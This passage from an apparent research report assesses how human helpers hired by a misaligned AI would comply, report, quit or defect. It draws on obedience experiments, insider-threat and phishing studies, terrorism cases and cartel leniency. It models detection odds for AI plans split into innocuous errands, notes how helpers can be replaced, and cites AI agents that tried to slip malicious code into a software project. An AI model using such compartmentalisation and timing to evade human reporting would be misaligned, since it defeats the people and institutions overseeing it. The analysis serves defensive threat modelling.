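Hofling's team also described the situation to nurses who had not been through it. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 student nurses said they would not give the drug. According to JoVE, several of the investigators had not expected much compliance either.

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange measured the same gap more thoroughly in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter told 149 students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier trial had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others, without mentioning these effects. He left the students alone to decide, and they could write the message, decline, or report the study to a research ethics committee by putting a form in a box in the next room.

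The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, and what a typical student at their university would do.

| Response | What students did | What others said they would do | What others expected of a typical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused without reporting | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

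Almost two thirds of the students thought they would report the study, but fewer than one in ten of those who faced the choice did so. The students expected worse of other people, but still estimated obedience at only about a quarter of its actual level.

Some of this gap may come from how the two groups met the request. People who read a written description could see the wrongdoing plainly before they gave an opinion about it. The students in the laboratory were dealing with a stern man, a form and a writing task, and had perhaps assumed that a university would not really harm anyone. Helpers would meet an AI's requests much as the laboratory students did, in the middle of doing something else. A survey of gig workers on whether they would carry out a suspicious job for an AI would therefore probably overstate their resistance by a wide margin, and an expert who imagines being in the helper's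 place might make the same mistake.

### Paid to cheat

None of these people were freelancers working from a stranger's written instructions, but the participants in a series of experiments published in *Nature* came closer. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to write instructions for someone who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each reported roll was worth its face value in cents. The true rolls came to 35 cents, and reporting all sixes would bring in 60. The researchers then hired 975 people through an online platform to carry out the instructions, and paid them more if they complied.

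When the instructions called for a six every time, about half of the human agents refused and about 40% complied. Three of the four AI models given the same instructions complied 98% of the time, and the fourth, Meta's Llama 3.3, 79%. A strongly worded prohibition at the end of the instructions sharply reduced the models' compliance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how often current systems would refuse.

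Forty per cent is low beside Hofling's 21 nurses out of 22, but it looks high compared with what people did when nobody was instructing them. In another of the experiments, 152 people reported the rolls themselves and kept the money, and 95% of them were honest. The comparison is rough because the researchers paid the two groups differently, but it suggests that many people will tell a small lie on somebody else's instructions that they would not tell on their own.

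In a second task, the agents declared another person's earnings for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross, and some of the instructions were to declare nothing. Köbis and colleagues found that 26% of the human agents declared nothing, compared with 61% of the AI agents. The share that declared everything was 35% for both, while 39% of the human agents and 4% of the AI agents declared part of the income.

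These people found a compromise between complying and refusing that they could live with, and might not have mentioned it to the person they were working for. Unlike an open refusal, such a compromise may go unnoticed until a later step fails.

### Would paid strangers behave the same way?

In all the experiments on refusal, the subjects could see the wrongdoing. The dose was on the label, the experimenter described the hallucinations, and the instructions were to report a six whatever the die showed. An AI that divided a harmful plan into ordinary errands might give its helpers nothing comparable to object to. Most would then refuse about as often as they refuse any other job.

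People who dislike the sound of a paid job also don't apply for it, so those who do will on average be more willing than students or nurses who were given a request they hadn't sought. Paid helpers may need the money, and on many platforms they depend on good reviews from the people who hire them. A freelancer at home usually has no colleague to consult.

There are also good reasons to expect more refusals. In these studies, the requests that people obeyed mostly had the backing of a hospital or a university, which an anonymous client lacks. Distance also makes refusal easier. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% went up to the highest level when he sat in the room, but only about a fifth did when he gave the orders by telephone. Hofling's nurses obeyed a voice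 on the phone, but following doctors' orders was part of their job. A gig worker has no such duty to a stranger and can close the chat without facing anyone.

Written requests also give people time to reconsider. A student at a door has a few seconds to decide about a robot, while a worker with a written request can put it aside, search for the company's name or show it to a friend. Online workers have seen plenty of fraud, and may well be suspicious for the selfish reason that they doubt they will get paid. Helpers could also get a criminal record, a risk that people who cheated on die rolls in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues did not face.

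The Köbis experiments are the nearest match, since they used paid strangers and written instructions. They suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of people will fully carry out a request that is plainly but trivially dishonest. Presumably fewer would carry out a plainly dangerous request, but the bomb trials at Harvard suggest that the share may not be close to zero.

A low rate of compliance need not delay a principal for long. If 26% of people comply with a request and their decisions are independent, finding one who complies takes about four attempts on average, which might take an afternoon if several applicants are waiting. But by then about three other people have read the request and refused, and any of them could tell someone.

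## Reporting: how often, how fast and with what effect

In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, tested how often employees report an approach by a possible spy. Posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, they sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. They adapted the three messages from ones real adversaries had used, and each went clearly further than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a short public account of the experiment, gives the reporting rate as "no more than 39%".

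Most research on reporting at work is about reporting colleagues. This experiment comes closer than most to the situation of an AI's helper, because an AI looking for helpers would often be a stranger messaging people with an offer. The employees did not have to inform on a friend or a boss and had little to lose by passing a stranger's message to their security office, but at least 61% of them did not report it.

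The result comes from a single company, in a region where many people work for the government or its contractors and regularly hear about foreign spies. A freelancer has probably had no such briefings and has no security office to report to. The only options may be a platform's complaint form, which looks useless, or a call to the police, which seems excessive. The reporting rate among freelancers could easily be lower than 39%, unless the request was much more alarming than a recruiter's message.

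MITRE's researchers also interviewed employees who had reported the messages and employees who had not, and found that the two groups differed in their attitudes and intentions. The public account does not describe these differences or break down the reports by message, so it is unclear whether people reported the first approach or waited for the third. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says the team leaves most of its research unpublished, partly to avoid giving adversaries an advantage.

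### Messages from strangers

*Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, by Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff of MITRE (2024), says that 35% of employees reported the 2020 messages. This is compatible with the 39% figure if 39% was an upper limit, as the words "no more than" suggest.

Their own experiment tested whether training makes people report more. Seventy-two MITRE employees volunteered for a study of safe professional networking. Half of them read security slides that listed warning signs such as flattery, urgency and requests for sensitive information. The other half read the same slides and then received practice messages for five weeks, with feedback on what they had correctly reported and what they had missed. Both groups then believed the study had ended, but over the next 12 months the researchers sent them 12 malicious messages and five harmless ones.

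The employees who had only read the slides reported 31% of the malicious messages, and those who had practised reported 55%. The difference lasted the whole year. Employees replied to malicious messages only about 4% of the time without practice and 1% with it, so most of those who did not report a message ignored it, which amounts to a refusal.

These rates are probably on the high side, because the participants were volunteers at MITRE, which works on national security, and all of them had just had some training. Employees who had been there longer reported fewer of the malicious messages, which may mean that the habit of reporting fades or that longer-serving employees trust their own judgment.

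Practice also led people to report more of the harmless messages, 18% instead of 8.5%. Caputo and colleagues consider a false alarm the least harmful mistake an employee can make. That is true for the employee, but somebody has to read the reports. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were malicious, employees with practice would report about 5 of those 10 and 180 of the 990 harmless ones, while employees without it would report about 3 and 84. In both cases three or four reports in a hundred would concern a real attempt, but the security office would have about twice as many reports to read if employees had practice.

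Employees reported a real recruiter much less often than the fake ones. In March 2022 a company recruiting for a foreign talent programme sent the same email to 57 MITRE employees over fifteen days. Massey (2023), a MITRE security director, told a National Academies meeting that three of them (5%) reported it. Fifty of the 57 held a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Those who did not report the email said they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it. Excluding the people who never saw it would put the reporting rate somewhat above 5%. The estimate is also imprecise, because three reports out of 57 are statistically compatible with any underlying rate between about 1% and 15%.

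The real recruiter sent one email with a professional offer, while the MITRE psychologists wrote three times and became blunter. That may explain much of the gap between the reporting rates of 5% and 35–39%. The employees who reported the real email told MITRE that they had found it plainly suspicious, and presumably the others had not.

Massey adds that reports of suspicious emails rose by 39% after an awareness campaign about the incident. This is a relative increase, which would raise a 5% reporting rate to about 7%, and it is unrelated to the 39% in the 2020 experiment.

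### What people say they would do

In surveys of whether people would report a colleague, the figures are much higher, at least for some kinds of colleague. Red Goat Cyber Security, a consultancy, asked 1,145 people in various countries and industries about five suspicious scenarios. In the most suspicious, the person kept strange hours and brought unauthorised people into the building. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 97% said they would report a contractor who did this and 96% a new member of staff, but only 14% would report a senior colleague.

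An AI that hires strangers online would be roughly in the contractor's position, since its helpers owe it no loyalty. An AI that manages a team, as Luna does at Andon Market, would be closer to the senior colleague. But respondents in this survey only said what they would do, and the 97% is probably as inflated as the students' predictions in Bocchiaro's experiment. The contrast with 14% is more believable, because respondents had no obvious reason to flatter themselves about contractors but not about bosses.

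People are less certain that they would report a coworker when an interviewer gives them time to think. For *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff of 16 financial services organisations about reporting a coworker's worrying behaviour. Some participants gave both positive and negative answers about whether they would report it. They wanted to, but not if doing so would harm them. *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (Davison, 2024) summarises the study, by researchers at Carleton University in Canada, for the US water industry's security network. It lists remedies that include clear policies, continuing training and incentives for employees who report.

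Hardly any of these remedies exist for someone doing a one-off job for an unknown client. A report could cost that person the fee and a good rating, and could draw attention to whatever they had already done. (Some accomplices report for the opposite reason, because they hope for leniency.)

### Clear breaches and grey areas

The US government requires people with security clearances to report worrying behaviour by their colleagues. It has long known that they seldom do. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, investigated why for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. They interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They could not calculate a reporting rate because the department did not track such reports.

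Participants were willing to report security breaches but mostly unwilling to report private troubles such as debt, drinking or emotional problems. They often could not see what a colleague's private life had to do with national security, and they feared that reporting would harm the colleague or themselves. They also found the rules confusing. But one supervisor insisted that if the matter was really important, "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security."

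The case of Jerry Whitworth, which Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe, makes that hard to believe. Whitworth was a US Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union as part of John Walker's spy ring. His colleagues saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without permission. They also saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew that he took such material home. All of this broke clear rules, but none of them reported him before his arrest in 1985. They assumed that he was trying to keep up with his work.

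A colleague did report Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel. Pollard's supervisor had caught him lying about his dealings with another agency. Pollard also handed in work late and requested so many Top Secret documents that they were becoming a burden on the clerk who logged them. The supervisor thought Pollard was just a bad employee and decided to get rid of him. Then a coworker saw Pollard leave the building late on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. The coworker's report made Pollard's conduct a security matter, and investigators confirmed that he was regularly removing large quantities of secret documents.

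Whitworth's colleagues and Pollard's supervisor had seen a lot, and each had an ordinary explanation for it. A helper who runs one errand for an AI sees less and can explain it more simply, perhaps by assuming that a client who wants a parcel left in an odd place is moving house. The Pollard case also depended on two people in one office, whose separate observations made sense once somebody combined them. Helpers in different cities who don't know of one another share no office, though a platform or bank that deals with several of them might serve the same purpose.

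*Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, examined whether an institution passes on what it knows. It took serious events that one part of the Defense Department had already recorded and checked whether the system that tracks security clearances had a matching report. Policy required one in every case.

| Event already on record elsewhere | Share with no matching security report |
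|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | 66–73% |
| Sexual assault | 82–92% |
| Arrest | 86–93% |
| Positive drug test | 91–98% |

These figures reflect failures to pass information from one office to another, though people sometimes misread them as evidence that witnesses stay silent. When someone tests positive for drugs, a laboratory and usually a commander already know. The rates may also be too high, since Dickerhoof and colleagues counted a report as missing if a security manager had filed it under an unexpected category or outside a set period. Even if many reports were misfiled, most of these events apparently never reached the people who decide on clearances.

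### The chance that at least one helper reports

A low reporting rate is less reassuring for a principal with many helpers, because one report may be enough. Suppose each of *n* helpers reports with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a given helper says nothing is 1 − *p*, the chance that all of them say nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one report is therefore

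1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each helper independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the rate in the real recruitment campaign, the chance that at least one of 20 helpers reports is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At the LinkedIn experiment's rate of 39%, the chance is 92% with only five helpers.

| Chance that each helper reports | 5 helpers | 20 helpers | 50 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
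| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 39% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

The recruitment campaign at MITRE is an example of this. Ninety-five per cent of the recipients said nothing to the security office, which still learned of the campaign, because with 57 recipients the chance of at least one report at a rate of 5% is about 95%. (This is no test of the formula, since the 5% comes from the same 57 people.)

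A reporting rate covers only people who saw something reportable, while *n* in the formula counts all the helpers, including those who saw nothing odd, so using the rate as *p* overstates the chance of a report. If only one helper in five has anything to notice, and 5% of those report it, then *p* for the average helper is 1% and the chance of a report from 20 helpers is 18%. Using 5% as *p* would give 64%. For an AI that splits a plan into ordinary errands, the share of helpers with anything to notice may matter more than how conscientious they are, and none of the studies of reporting measure that share.

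### When helpers do not decide independently

The formula also assumes that helpers decide independently whether to report, which is doubtful if they all received similar requests. Suppose half of all plans look innocent to everyone and are never reported, while each helper has a 10% chance of reporting the other half. A helper's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report from 20 helpers is now half of 1 − 0.9^20, or 44%. Adding helpers raises this towards 50% but no further, because nobody reports the plans that look innocent.

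Helpers who know about each other may also leave reporting to someone else. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% among students who thought one other person was listening and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

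With these rates, the formula gives nearly the same chance that at least one bystander acts for all three group sizes. The chance is 85% with one bystander at 85%, 86% with two at 62% each, and 84% with five at 31% each. The extra bystanders would have made each person less likely to act by about enough to cancel the advantage of having more people.

The economics of this is known as the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose everyone gains *b* if somebody reports, and whoever reports pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A person who reports ends up with *b* − *c* for certain. A person who stays silent gets *b* only if one of the other *n* − 1 people reports. If each of them stays silent with probability *q*, that happens with probability 1 − *q*^(*n*−1). People are indifferent between the two choices when

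*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which means *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that nobody reports is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If the loss from reporting is half the gain, the chance of at least one report is 75% with two people and 52% with twenty. In this model, more helpers make a report less likely, the reverse of the simple formula's result.

Real groups often do better. In a 2019 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and the chance rose with the number of people present. But a strange request in an inbox is easier to misread than a street fight, and the recipient, unlike a bystander, can't see whether anyone else is dealing with it.

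The volunteer's dilemma also arises only when people know that others could act. Staff in a café run by an AI know this, but a courier who believes they are the only person involved cannot leave the reporting to nineteen other couriers. Compartmentalisation therefore gives each helper less to notice but also removes one excuse for doing nothing. A lone courier may still assume that the platform is checking its clients, much as the Harvard students may have counted on the guards.

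Helpers can also make each other more likely to report. Colleagues who compare notes may realise that two requests that seemed harmless separately look suspicious together. After a first report, an investigator can question the other helpers directly. However, Wood and Marshall-Mies note that investigators rarely learn anything of concern even when they question supervisors and coworkers during a routine clearance review. Some of these dependencies between helpers raise the chance of a report and others lower it, and nobody has measured them among people hired online. The 64% is therefore a rough guide to what 20 moderately suspicious strangers might do, and the figure should be lower for plans that look innocent.

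### How quickly reports arrive

People who do report can be very fast if reporting is easy. The best evidence comes from studies of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get passwords or money. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. The employees received simulated phishing emails and had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious ones. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes and roughly a third within half an hour. Employees kept using the button throughout the study, so novelty alone does not explain the early reports.

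Even a report made within a few minutes can come too late for the first victims. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that people who fall for a phishing email typically do so in less than a minute. In simulated attacks, 20% of recipients reported the email, as did 11% of those who had clicked on it. The people who clicked are more like an AI's helpers, because they had already done what the sender wanted. Some evidently had second thoughts soon afterward and were willing to admit their mistake.

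Phishing reports are quick because the employee only has to press a button. A specialist can then delete the same email from thousands of inboxes. A person who has spent an afternoon moving equipment for a stranger has to work out whom to tell and how to explain it, and the work is harder to undo.

Fraud inside companies is perhaps a better guide to slower schemes. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases for the 2024 edition of its report on occupational fraud. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and just over half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had gone on for 12 months before anyone detected it.

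That year includes the time before anybody noticed anything, so it overstates how long witnesses hesitate. The data also leave out frauds that nobody discovered, so the true median may well be longer. Tips are the most common way for such schemes to come to light, but they usually come late. An AI plan that relied on people and took a week would be over long before a tip on that timescale, whereas one that took years would be at considerable risk of exposure.

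### What happens after a report

In August 2001, staff at a flight school in Minnesota became worried about a student who wanted to train on a jumbo jet simulator although he had little flying experience and no licence. He had also paid mostly in cash. They phoned the FBI on 15 August, and the next day agents arrested the student, Zacarias Moussaoui, for staying in the country longer than he was allowed.

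The report had reached people with the power to act, and they had acted within about a day. Agents in Minneapolis correctly suspected that Moussaoui might be planning to hijack a plane. They wanted to search his laptop and belongings, but FBI headquarters did not think they had enough evidence for a warrant. The agents got one only after the attacks of 11 September, 26 days after the arrest. Moussaoui was a member of al-Qaeda, and the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, later concluded that publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot.

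Ten years later, by contrast, a report by a business led to an arrest in 22 days. On 1 February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI that Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, had ordered a chemical that he could use to make an explosive. The freight company that was to hold the delivery for him had separately become suspicious and contacted the police. The supplier also asked Aldawsari what the order was for, and he eventually cancelled it in frustration. Agents watched him, searched his flat and found other ingredients he had bought in the preceding months and a journal describing his plans. They arrested him on 23 February, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

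The FBI detained Moussaoui much faster than it did Aldawsari, so speed does not explain why one report stopped an attack and the other did not. Aldawsari was acting alone and needed the chemical, so his arrest ended the plan. Moussaoui's fellow conspirators were already in the country and did not depend on him, so their plan went ahead without him. The agents in Texas also had a specific chemical order to investigate and a second report that supported the first, while those in Minnesota correctly suspected a student mainly because he behaved oddly.

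An AI's helpers would often be in the flight school's position. They could describe their own part, and the police might stop it, but the AI could replace them and continue elsewhere. The lasting damage from a report therefore depends on whether it leads investigators from the helper to the principal. The chemical supplier's report led directly to the principal, Aldawsari, because he had ordered the chemicals himself.

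Sometimes a good report sits in a file. John Walker's former wife, Barbara, told the FBI in November 1984 that he was a spy. The agent who interviewed her did not think the matter worth pursuing, and nobody acted on the report until a supervisor reviewed it some months later. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and Whitworth, whose colleagues had not reported what they noticed, gave himself up soon afterwards. Barbara Walker had known about the spying for years, so her own hesitation delayed the case far longer than the FBI's did, but many plans could have been completed in the six months between her report and the arrest.

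People who stop a harmful step do not necessarily report it. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered the incident through its own security monitoring.

A plan can therefore be much more likely to be reported than to be stopped by a report. Suppose a plan lasts 40 days and uses one new helper a day, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting at once. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If investigators need 22 days to act, as they did with Aldawsari, only reports from the first 18 days arrive in time, and the chance of at least one of those is 60%. If investigators also dismiss half of all reports as false alarms, the chance that a given helper makes a report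 they act on falls to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one such report in time falls to 37%.

In the same example, an awareness campaign as successful as MITRE's, which increased reporting by 39%, would raise the 37% to about 47%. Cutting the response time from 22 days to five would raise it to about 59% with no additional reports.

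## Quitting and changing sides

A helper who has started work can still quit or change sides. If a courier finds a better job and hands back the keys, the principal has to find another courier and explain the work again. If the courier takes the keys to the police instead, the plan may be over. These two kinds of defection happen for different reasons. Labour statistics give a fair idea of how often people simply quit. The best evidence on betrayal comes from companies that fixed prices together and then informed on each other.

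### Leaving quietly

In the United States, 2.1% of employees quit their jobs in October 2026, according to official figures reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Millions of people quit in a typical month. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports 3.1 million quits in July.

Suppose an AI needs the same five people for six months, and each has an independent 2.1% chance of quitting in any month. The chance that a given person stays for all six months is 0.979^6, or 88%. The chance that all five stay is 0.979^30, or 53%. The AI has a 36% chance of losing exactly one person and an 11% chance of losing two or more.

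Some helpers, such as a bank clerk with access to accounts, are useful because of a job they hold elsewhere. If the bank dismisses the clerk, the AI loses that access, even if the clerk would have kept helping. Irwin puts the rate of layoffs and discharges at 1% a month. Adding this to the quit rate gives 3.1% a month, and the chance of keeping all five people falls to 39%.

Gig workers probably leave sooner. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute found from the bank's account data that more than half of customers who earned money through online platforms stopped within a year. At a constant rate, that is a loss of at least 5.6% of the remaining workers each month.

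| Monthly chance that each person leaves | Five people all stay six months | Ten people all stay six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (quits) | 53% | 28% |
| 3.1% (quits and dismissals) | 39% | 15% |
| 5.6% (online platform work) | 18% | 3% |

None of these rates fits an AI's helpers closely. The official figures include people who have been in the same job for twenty years, whereas new recruits tend to leave sooner. The platform figure is ten years old, and someone who gives up platform work may first finish every job they have accepted. People also don't leave independently, since they quit more readily when other jobs are plentiful, and friends may go together. If departures are linked, the team is more likely to stay whole than the table shows, but when it does lose people, it is more likely to lose several at once.

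Good public figures on no-shows in gig work are hard to find. A missed booking usually delays the AI less than a resignation because the worker may still turn up, as the habitually late employee at Andon Market did.

How much a resignation delays the principal depends on why it needed that person. Almost anyone can take over from someone who carried boxes. Replacing the person whose name is on the lease may mean finding new premises, and a new recruit cannot inherit a bank clerk's access. An AI can keep a record of every instruction it gave, which should make handovers easier, but it has no record of what the helper learned on the job and never mentioned. Each replacement also adds another person who knows something about the work, and the risk of exposure tends to grow with the size and age of a secret group.

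### How a leniency programme starts a race

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. It has no single principal, but every member knows what the agreement is for, breaks the law by taking part and holds evidence against the others. Competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency to a member that confesses.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes how the American programme became effective. The original version was ambiguous, and about one company a year applied. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered automatic amnesty from fines and prison to the first member that comes forward before an investigation begins. Applications rose to about two a month. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

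Only the first company in a cartel to confess gets full amnesty. In 2000 the auction house Christie's, which had fixed commissions with its rival Sotheby's, confessed to American and European authorities. Christie's escaped a criminal fine in the United States, while Sotheby's paid $45 million and its former chairman went to prison.

Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, write the choice facing each member as an inequality. In simplified form, a company stays in the cartel as long as

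*V* − *θΩ* > *D* − *L*.

Here *V* is the profit from staying, *θ* is the chance that the authorities uncover the cartel and *Ω* is the penalty if they do. *D* is the profit from leaving and competing normally, and *L* is whatever penalty remains after a confession.

Suppose *V* is $10 million, *D* is $4 million and *Ω* is $20 million. Without leniency, a company that confesses pays the full penalty and loses $16 million. It would do better to stay even if detection were certain, because it would then lose only $10 million. With full amnesty, *L* is zero and a company that confesses gains $4 million. Staying is then better only if *θ* is below 30%.

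The race begins because *θ* includes the chance that another member will confess. A company that puts the risk of ordinary detection at 10% has no reason to confess. If it comes to believe that a nervous rival may go to the authorities, *θ* can rise above 30%, and the company should then try to confess first. The rival can make the same calculation. A cartel can therefore collapse even though all its members would prefer it to continue, because none trusts the others to stay silent.

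Partial leniency has a weaker effect. In the United States, customers can still sue a company that receives amnesty. If their claims came to $5 million in the example, the company would not confess until *θ* reached 55%. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has shown that partial leniency can even strengthen a cartel, because members can use the threat of confessing to discipline anyone who cheats on the agreement.

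### What leniency has achieved

Researchers can study only the cartels that authorities caught, so they must infer what happened to the rest. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) does this by testing a model of cartel behaviour on 20 years of US cases. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when the programme starts. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller's results fit both predictions, though the later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had become harder to find.

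Levenstein and Suslow's two studies give less clear evidence. The earlier one covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Their risk of breaking up rose significantly after 1995, but authorities were also pursuing international cartels harder by then, so the rise can't be attributed to leniency alone.

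In the same sample, the cartels that ended with an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average. A tougher policy may quickly end the less stable cartels and leave the more stable ones to be caught later, when they are older, so this average doesn't show that amnesty prolongs cartels.

The later study covers 524 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In the 247 price-fixing cases with enough data to analyze, Levenstein and Suslow found no significant link between the stronger amnesty of 1993 and the rate at which cartels broke up. Fewer new cartels may have formed, but that result was not statistically significant. They suggest that prosecutors, busy with the large international cases that amnesty brought in, may have spent less time looking for local cartels. Leniency probably helps authorities find cartels, but it remains uncertain whether it shortens the life of the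 average cartel.

Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. Most cartel members evidently wait to confess until they have a specific reason to think somebody will be caught. If an AI relies on witting helpers, a single report could do more damage than the information in it would do alone, because once the police start asking questions, every guilty helper has a reason to talk before the others do.

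Companies also tend to confess when a cartel is no longer profitable. Levenstein and Suslow describe how the French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, gave evidence about another in methionine, a feed additive. An outside competitor had made the methionine agreement nearly worthless. Rhône-Poulenc said nothing about a third cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Shell applied for leniency over a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the cartel's members met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices.

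Leniency applications later fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021 across the jurisdictions covered by the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). Fewer companies may be forming cartels, or fewer may think it worthwhile to confess.

An AI's helpers would usually have less reason to stay silent than these companies did. A cartel can bring in millions every year, while a freelancer is protecting a fee and perhaps the next job. But a freelancer can't count on automatic amnesty, and may not know that prosecutors make deals with people who come forward. A guilty helper who expects a full penalty for confessing is in the same position as a cartel member before 1993, and will probably keep quiet even if the fee was small.

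### A million dollars and a call-centre wage

In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, travelled to the United States on a tourist visa to recruit an employee of Tesla's factory in Nevada. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), he met the employee many times and promised $1 million for putting malware on the company's network. Kriuchkov and his associates planned to copy the company's data and demand a ransom for not publishing it.

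The employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Pressman (2020) writes in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* that the employee called the FBI directly. The FBI monitored some of the discussions and arrested Kriuchkov on 22 August, about three weeks after the first trip to Nevada. Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty.

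This was a report rather than a defection, since nothing suggests that the employee ever meant to help. To Kriuchkov, it would have looked much like defection. If the employee had refused, Kriuchkov would have looked for someone else, but by appearing interested, the employee kept the conspirators occupied while the FBI listened.

Five years later, criminals successfully bribed overseas customer support agents for Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customer records. They used the details to pose as Coinbase staff and talk customers into handing over their money. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that the thieves obtained data on more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

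Some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, a contractor that paid its staff there $500 to $700 a month. Sergio Garcia, an investigator of cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages often make such workers easier to bribe. That is plausible, but the million dollars offered to the Tesla employee would also have been a fortune to most factory employees. The Tesla employee would have received the money only after planting the software, and had to trust a stranger to pay. The task was also plainly sabotage, whereas the support agents copied records in the software they used every day, which may have felt less like a crime.

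The criminals who targeted Coinbase also had more people to choose from than Kriuchkov, who, as far as the public record shows, depended on one person. In *Protecting our customers* (2025), Coinbase says that the cash offers won over "a small group of insiders". A person familiar with the case told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also approached staff at other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully. Nobody has published how many agents refused the money or reported the offer. Even if most did, the thieves needed only a few to accept, as long as no report led to action before they finished copying the data.

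A plan can survive the loss of its helpers if they have already done their part. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says the company's own monitoring caught the agents, whom it fired. The theft had started in December 2024, and TaskUs dismissed staff in January, less than a month after Coinbase discovered it. That was fast for workplace fraud, but firing the agents could not bring back the records, and in May the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the breach quiet.

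Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported an arrest that December, a year after the theft began.

### Helpers with no guilt to trade

Leniency gives an unwitting helper little reason to report to the police before others do. Someone who delivered a parcel in good faith has usually committed no crime and so faces no punishment, which means both *Ω* and *L* in the cartel inequality are close to zero.

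But an innocent helper also has much less to fear from reporting, since they stand to lose only a fee, and they may well be angry when they learn they were tricked. Some might still feel loyal to a client who had been friendly and paid on time, especially if they found the accusation hard to believe. Others would feel foolish, or would see no point in going to the police about a job that was already finished. The low reporting rates among people who had nothing to hide suggest that many would stop work and say nothing.

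Stopping protects unwitting helpers from liability for later steps, but reporting early is better evidence of innocence than explaining themselves after the police call. They may therefore feel some of the same pressure to speak first that a cartel member does, particularly if they worry that the police won't believe them.

Such a helper has less to reveal than a cartel member, who can hand over meeting minutes and the names of everyone present. A courier may have only an address and a few messages from an account that no longer exists.

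A reward can tempt both witting and unwitting helpers to report an AI, because they don't need to have done anything wrong or know much about the plan to claim it. Cécile Aubert, Patrick Rey and William Kovacic argued in a 2006 paper that authorities could deter cartels more effectively by paying individual employees to come forward. The same approach could work with an AI's helpers, but only if they had heard of the reward and realised that reporting their odd job might qualify. A large reward would also attract people with nothing useful to report.

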